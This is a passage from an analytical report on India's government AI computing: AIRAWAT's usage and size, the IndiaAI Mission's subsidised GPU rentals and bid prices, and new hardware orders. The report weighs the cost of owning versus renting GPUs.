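MeitY's funding of language research probably helps explain the concentration on language. The ministry runs Bhashini, a programme to provide translation and other language technology in all 22 languages that India's constitution recognises. Ahsan and colleagues had Bhashini funding, and Doddapaneni and colleagues had a ministry grant through the programme. Bhogale and colleagues thank the ministry and C-DAC together but don't mention Bhashini. A group that already has ministry funding is presumably well placed to get time on the ministry's computer, though none of the papers describes how the group got access.

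Three papers from two institutions are not a representative sample of the work of 1,400 users. C-DAC has also installed software for simulating molecules, air flow and the climate, which suggests that it expects scientists from other fields, but proof that they use the machine is harder to find. *The Role of Quantum Computing in Advancing Scientific High-Performance Computing* (2025) acknowledges C-DAC for computing resources but names no machine. *'Targeting' the search*, a biology paper on molecules that attack bacteria, credits a C-DAC bioinformatics facility in Pune that is separate from AIRAWAT.

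Papers that credit AIRAWAT by name are also hard to find, though some may well exist. nasscom's guide tells start-ups to credit the "AIRAWAT PSAI System" in anything they publish. Part of the reason could be that researchers still use the older name. Ahsan and colleagues were still writing "Param Siddhi" in 2025, two years after C-DAC had joined the two systems. The old name also makes it impossible to know which half of the cluster ran their jobs.

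### A government-backed model trained elsewhere

BharatGen, a government-backed project to build Indian AI models, trained its PARAM-1 language model on a private company's cluster rather than on AIRAWAT. C-DAC calls its supercomputers PARAM, but the model has no connection to them. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cluster belonged to Yotta, the company behind Shakti Cloud, and had 64 nodes with eight H100 GPUs each, or 512 in all.

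BharatGen trained PARAM-1, a Hindi and English model with 2.9 billion parameters, from scratch in three phases of 5 trillion, 2 trillion and 0.5 trillion tokens. The first phase used all 64 nodes and the other two used 32. The PARAM-1 paper also mentions "tens of billions" of tokens, which is probably a mistake.

AIRAWAT could have done this job, but only by displacing other users. Training on 7.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, or 290,000 A100 GPU hours at 40% efficiency. That would occupy all of AIRAWAT-PSAI for 18 days, or a quarter of it for about ten weeks. The H100 is roughly three times as fast at this kind of arithmetic, so Yotta's cluster would have needed about ten days at the same efficiency.

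The language papers involved much smaller jobs, which can run on a machine shared with hundreds of other users. AIRAWAT's 500-hour allowance and queue suit that kind of work. Pundalik and colleagues don't explain in their account of the infrastructure why they chose Yotta for PARAM-1, so the choice doesn't show that C-DAC can't support larger models. They may have wanted faster chips or a cluster to themselves, or Yotta may have had GPUs free when they needed them.

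## Expansion targets, purchases and the IndiaAI Mission

### Three figures for AIRAWAT's size

When AIRAWAT entered the TOP500 list in May 2023, MeitY already had a roadmap to expand it to 1,000 AI petaflops, according to Governance Now's *India's AIRAWAT ranks 75th in top 500 supercomputing list* (2023). The stated purpose was to meet "current AI computational needs", but the announcement gave no date, budget or hardware. At the performance per GPU implied by the official figure of 410 AI petaflops, the expansion would require about 950 A100s in addition to the existing 656.

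Two years later, MeitY's *National Supercomputing Mission* (2025), a backgrounder published that April, gave a lower figure. It describes a proof of concept of 200 AI petaflops that would be "scalable to a peak compute of 790 AI petaflops". The 790 figure probably predates the 1,000 target rather than replacing it. The backgrounder describes the proof of concept in the future tense, then gives its 2023 ranking in the next sentence, so the description was probably copied from a text written before the machine existed. "Scalable" also refers only to what the design allows, not to a commitment to buy more hardware.

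Magesh, C-DAC's director general, put the machine at 538 AI petaflops in his 2026 article for Elets eGov, up from 410. He didn't explain the increase, and no public source appears to identify the added hardware or when C-DAC installed it. The National Supercomputing Mission still listed 82 nodes and 656 A100s in July 2026, and TOP500 has left its entry unchanged. Adding more nodes of the same kind wouldn't give exactly 538, since 25 would bring the total to 534 and 26 would bring it to 539. Only the 410 figure can be checked against a published hardware list.

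### How the IndiaAI Mission supplies GPUs

While AIRAWAT grew slowly, if at all, the government found another way to provide computing power. In March 2024 the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with Rs 10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees) over five years. Computing subsidies take more than 40% of that budget, according to an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, cited in Sahdev's *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026). The initial goal was 10,000 GPUs, which private companies would own and the Mission would subsidise people to rent.

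MeitY invited companies to apply in August 2024. Nineteen applied, ten passed the technical review, and MeitY opened their price bids in January 2025, according to its *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). For each type of chip, the lowest bid set the price. The lowest bidder joined the panel of approved providers first, and the others could join by matching its price. "Empanelment", the official term for a place on the panel, lasts three years, with a possible fourth. It permits a company to sell at the agreed price but is not an order.

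Researchers, students, start-ups, small companies and government bodies apply through IndiaAI's portal. They log in with a government digital identity, prove they are eligible, and estimate their project's cost. Requests too large for automatic approval go to a committee, which takes applications until the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions around the 10th of the next. Approved users have 30 days to start. The Mission pays up to 40% of the cost, and the user pays the provider the rest.

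### GPUs offered, GPUs installed and hours granted

Bidders in the first round offered more than 18,000 GPUs, well above the goal. A second round raised the total to 34,333 in May 2025, according to MeitY's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). The ministry called this "national compute capacity", but by June providers had installed only about half of it, some 17,300 GPUs, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* reports that Yotta, NxtGen and E2E Networks had made significant progress, while Jio Platforms and CtrlS had not deployed their GPUs.

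IANS reported that a minister told Parliament the Mission had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs by March 2026. In February, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had promised 20,000 more "in the coming weeks", according to Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026). Later press reports put the total at 62,000. It's unclear how many of those GPUs are in working servers and how many exist only in bids, so 38,231 is the safer figure.

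GPU hours are a better measure of the programme's size. By August 2026 the Mission had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). ANI had reported the same totals two weeks earlier in *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Running continuously, 38,231 GPUs could supply all those hours in about ten days. AIRAWAT's 656 GPUs, which are slower than many of the Mission's, would need more than a year and a half.

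Sanctioned hours are the GPU time users are allowed, and the government does not appear to have published how many were used. The remaining capacity wasn't necessarily idle, because providers also have ordinary customers. But in October 2026 a senior official said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

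Government bodies had the most projects, with 78 of the 190 approved by March 2026. Start-ups and small companies had 76, and academics and students had 36.

In response to the weak demand, the government plans to encourage providers to sell capacity abroad at commercial rates. It will also buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders in a new round for 10,000 GPUs and allocate it as people apply. The officials who described the plan to Business Standard gave no total cost. If the government bought every hour at the average bid of about Rs 115, it would pay roughly Rs 5,000 crore, nearly half the Mission's budget, for 47 times as many hours as it had sanctioned by August.

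### What users pay

The average subsidised price is about Rs 65 per GPU hour. Before the subsidy, the average bid was Rs 115.85, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. Neither average is a good guide to the cost of training a large model, because prices differ widely by chip. These were some of the lowest bids in May 2025 for a single NVIDIA GPU without a reservation:

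| GPU | Lowest bid, Rs per hour | After a 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| L4, a small chip mainly for inference | 45 | 27 |
| A100 with 80 GB of memory | 136 | 82 |
| H200 | 140 | 84 |
| H100 | 153 | 92 |
| B200 | 323 | 194 |

Even with the full subsidy, all the larger chips in the table cost more than Rs 65. Vaishnaw compared the average bid with a global rate of $2.50 to $3, or up to about Rs 259, which makes Indian prices look less than half as high. The global rate is probably for high-end GPUs, so it should be compared with his figure for those, about Rs 150, which is still cheap but is 58% of Rs 259. Some commercial prices were also lower than the rate he used. NeevCloud, an Indian provider, claimed to rent out GPUs for $1.69 an hour, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside India's supercomputing journey*.

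Prices fell between the two rounds, though this may not reflect lower costs. One bidder, CyFuture, bid exactly 10% below the previous lowest price for the H100, the 80 GB A100 and Intel's Gaudi 2, and exactly 20% below it for AMD's MI300X. CyFuture probably based its bids on its rivals' published prices.

### The system on order in Delhi

By August 2026 the government had also issued a purchase order for an AI system of its own, with a capacity of about 1.1 exaflops (1,100 petaflops). It will be housed in a Delhi data centre run by the National Informatics Centre (NIC), the government's IT services body. ANI's account of the parliamentary answer doesn't include the supplier, the chips, the delivery date or the numerical precision used for the 1.1-exaflop figure.

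The figure is almost certainly in AI petaflops, because a 64-bit exaflop machine would cost more than the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. It would need more than 27,000 B200s, the newest NVIDIA chip in the Mission's 2025 bids, since each can do only about 40 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic. The Mission's chief executive has put the cost of 1,000 GPUs at Rs 500 to 800 crore, according to *India AI Mission CEO highlights plans to scale GPU capacity beyond 100000*, so 27,000 would cost at least Rs 13,500 crore.

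In 16-bit arithmetic, a B200 has a peak of about 4.5 petaflops with sparsity and half that without. About 245 of them would be enough if the government counted sparsity, or 490 if it did not. If it did, as it had for AIRAWAT, the Delhi system would have 2.7 times AIRAWAT's 410 AI petaflops and 22 times the 50 AI petaflops of NIC's existing machine. It would also exceed the 1,000 AI petaflops that MeitY had planned for AIRAWAT, though in a different city and under a different operator.

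### Netweb's order for B200 systems

In September 2025 Netweb, which installed the AIRAWAT proof of concept, announced an order worth Rs 1,734 crore for servers with eight B200 GPUs each. The company would deliver the servers between January and September 2026 and described the order as a contribution to the IndiaAI Mission, according to Entrepreneur India's *Netweb Technologies Secures INR 1,734 Cr Order to Strengthen AI infrastructure*. The article does not name the buyer or the site.

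This is probably not the Delhi machine. At the chief executive's prices, 490 B200s would cost at most about Rs 390 crore, less than a quarter of the Rs 1,734 crore order. The full order would buy between 2,200 and 3,500 GPUs.

Netweb's order better matches the "secure national GPU cluster" described in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026). In February 2026 the government was setting up this cluster, with 3,000 "next-generation" GPUs, for sovereign and strategic uses. If the order were for those 3,000 GPUs, it would work out at Rs 58 lakh (5.8 million rupees) per GPU, which is within the chief executive's range. The delivery dates fit too. This evidence is circumstantial, and the buyer could instead be one of the Mission's private providers.

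### The 20-petaflop machine in Bengaluru

C-DAC's next large machine, a 20-petaflop PARAM Rudra system in Bengaluru, is part of the National Supercomputing Mission. It is built with servers that C-DAC designed and will use the second version of C-DAC's Trinetra network, which runs at 200 gigabits a second, the same speed as each InfiniBand link in AIRAWAT. C-DAC tested an earlier version, which ran at half that speed, on a 1-petaflop machine in Pune.

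In December 2025 C-DAC was still commissioning a 20-petaflop national facility, according to the Department of Science and Technology's *Indigenous Initiatives for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Specific Supercomputers* (2025). This is very likely the Bengaluru machine, though the department doesn't name the city. The department called the facility India's largest set-up for simulation and AI, but Yotta's Shakti Cloud has a LINPACK score more than four times as high.

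C-DAC may have finished the Bengaluru system since then. The National Supercomputing Mission had 37 machines with about 39 petaflops in December 2025, and 40 machines with 68 petaflops by September 2026, according to IANS. IANS doesn't name the Bengaluru system, but three new machines are unlikely to have added 29 petaflops unless it was one of them. The mission normally counts 64-bit petaflops, so the system should have a higher 64-bit peak than AIRAWAT's 13 petaflops. Its speed for AI work is unknown because none of these accounts gives a GPU count or an AI performance figure.

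### Mission money for AIRAWAT

None of these official accounts shows IndiaAI Mission money allocated to AIRAWAT. The ministry funded the proof of concept under a National Program on AI, before the Mission existed. The February 2026 backgrounder lists AIRAWAT among the country's AI resources but doesn't connect it to the Mission's budget. The 2026 parliamentary answers, as IANS and ANI reported them, cover the private providers and the Delhi order but don't mention AIRAWAT. A more detailed budget document could still show an allocation.

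Lack of money is probably not why AIRAWAT has stayed at its present size. Expanding it from 410 to 1,000 AI petaflops would have taken 118 more DGX A100 nodes in 2023, but 17 servers with eight B200s each would now be enough. At the chief executive's prices, they would cost about Rs 70 to 110 crore, or roughly 1% of the Mission's budget. MeitY has not explained why it put its new capacity elsewhere.

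### Owning or renting

In 2020 NITI Aayog preferred a public machine because renting from a cloud company would leave users' data with an outside firm and make it expensive to move. The Mission's tender largely removed the cost of moving data. The lowest bids for transfers in and out were zero, against list prices of Rs 8 and Rs 14.82 per gigabyte. Storage is still more expensive than on AIRAWAT, at Rs 1,200 a month for a terabyte of fast storage, compared with C-DAC's Rs 350.

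The concern about outside companies handling data is better founded. Most of the providers are Indian companies, and the portal's rules require access controls and regular audits. But two providers offered Inferentia and Trainium chips, which Amazon makes for its own cloud. Users who choose those chips are sending their data to one of the foreign companies that NITI Aayog had in mind. The secure cluster suggests that the government shares this concern about its most sensitive work. Publicly available text for training a language model needs little such protection.

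Renting from private providers is now cheaper than using AIRAWAT for most users. AIRAWAT charged Rs 160 an hour for an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, while the lowest private bid for an A100 with 80 gigabytes was Rs 136 before any subsidy. The gap is larger for newer chips. The 7-billion-parameter training run that would cost about Rs 1.5 crore on AIRAWAT would take about 31,000 GPU-hours on H100s, which are about three times as fast, and would cost about Rs 48 lakh at the lowest bid, or Rs 29 lakh with the full subsidy.

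Whether renting is cheaper for the state is harder to establish, because C-DAC's prices don't show its costs and the providers' bids may be too low to last. Officials told Business Standard that companies couldn't offer these prices to foreign customers, and that the changes to the tender were meant to keep the providers profitable. A GPU bought for Rs 50 to 80 lakh and used continuously for five years costs Rs 114 to 183 an hour, probably before electricity and staff. The H100 bids are in the same range. An owner whose GPUs are in use only half the time would need to charge twice as much to recover the purchase price.

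The choice therefore depends largely on the risk of idle GPUs. Public machines appear to be well used. The National Supercomputing Mission's systems had an overall utilisation of more than 85%, according to MeitY's April 2025 backgrounder, but that figure covers mostly simulation, and there is no separate figure for AIRAWAT. Under the IndiaAI Mission's original terms, private providers carried the risk because the state paid only when someone used a GPU. The planned five-year purchases would transfer much of that risk to the state without giving it the hardware.

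Private companies have been faster. Ten months after MeitY opened the tender, they had installed 26 times as many GPUs as AIRAWAT has, though some, including Yotta, already ran GPU clouds. They also buy newer chips, while AIRAWAT still uses one from 2020. Yotta plans to order 50,000 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 of its GB300s, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026).

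Sahdev argues that the state should spend more on data in Indian languages and less on computing in either form, because the price of computing falls without public help. He expects a GPU to be outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight. He gives no figures for how quickly Indian rental prices are falling, but ageing hardware is a problem for a public owner that replaces it slowly. It is also a reason to be cautious about buying five years of GPU time in advance, unless the contracts let the government move to newer chips.
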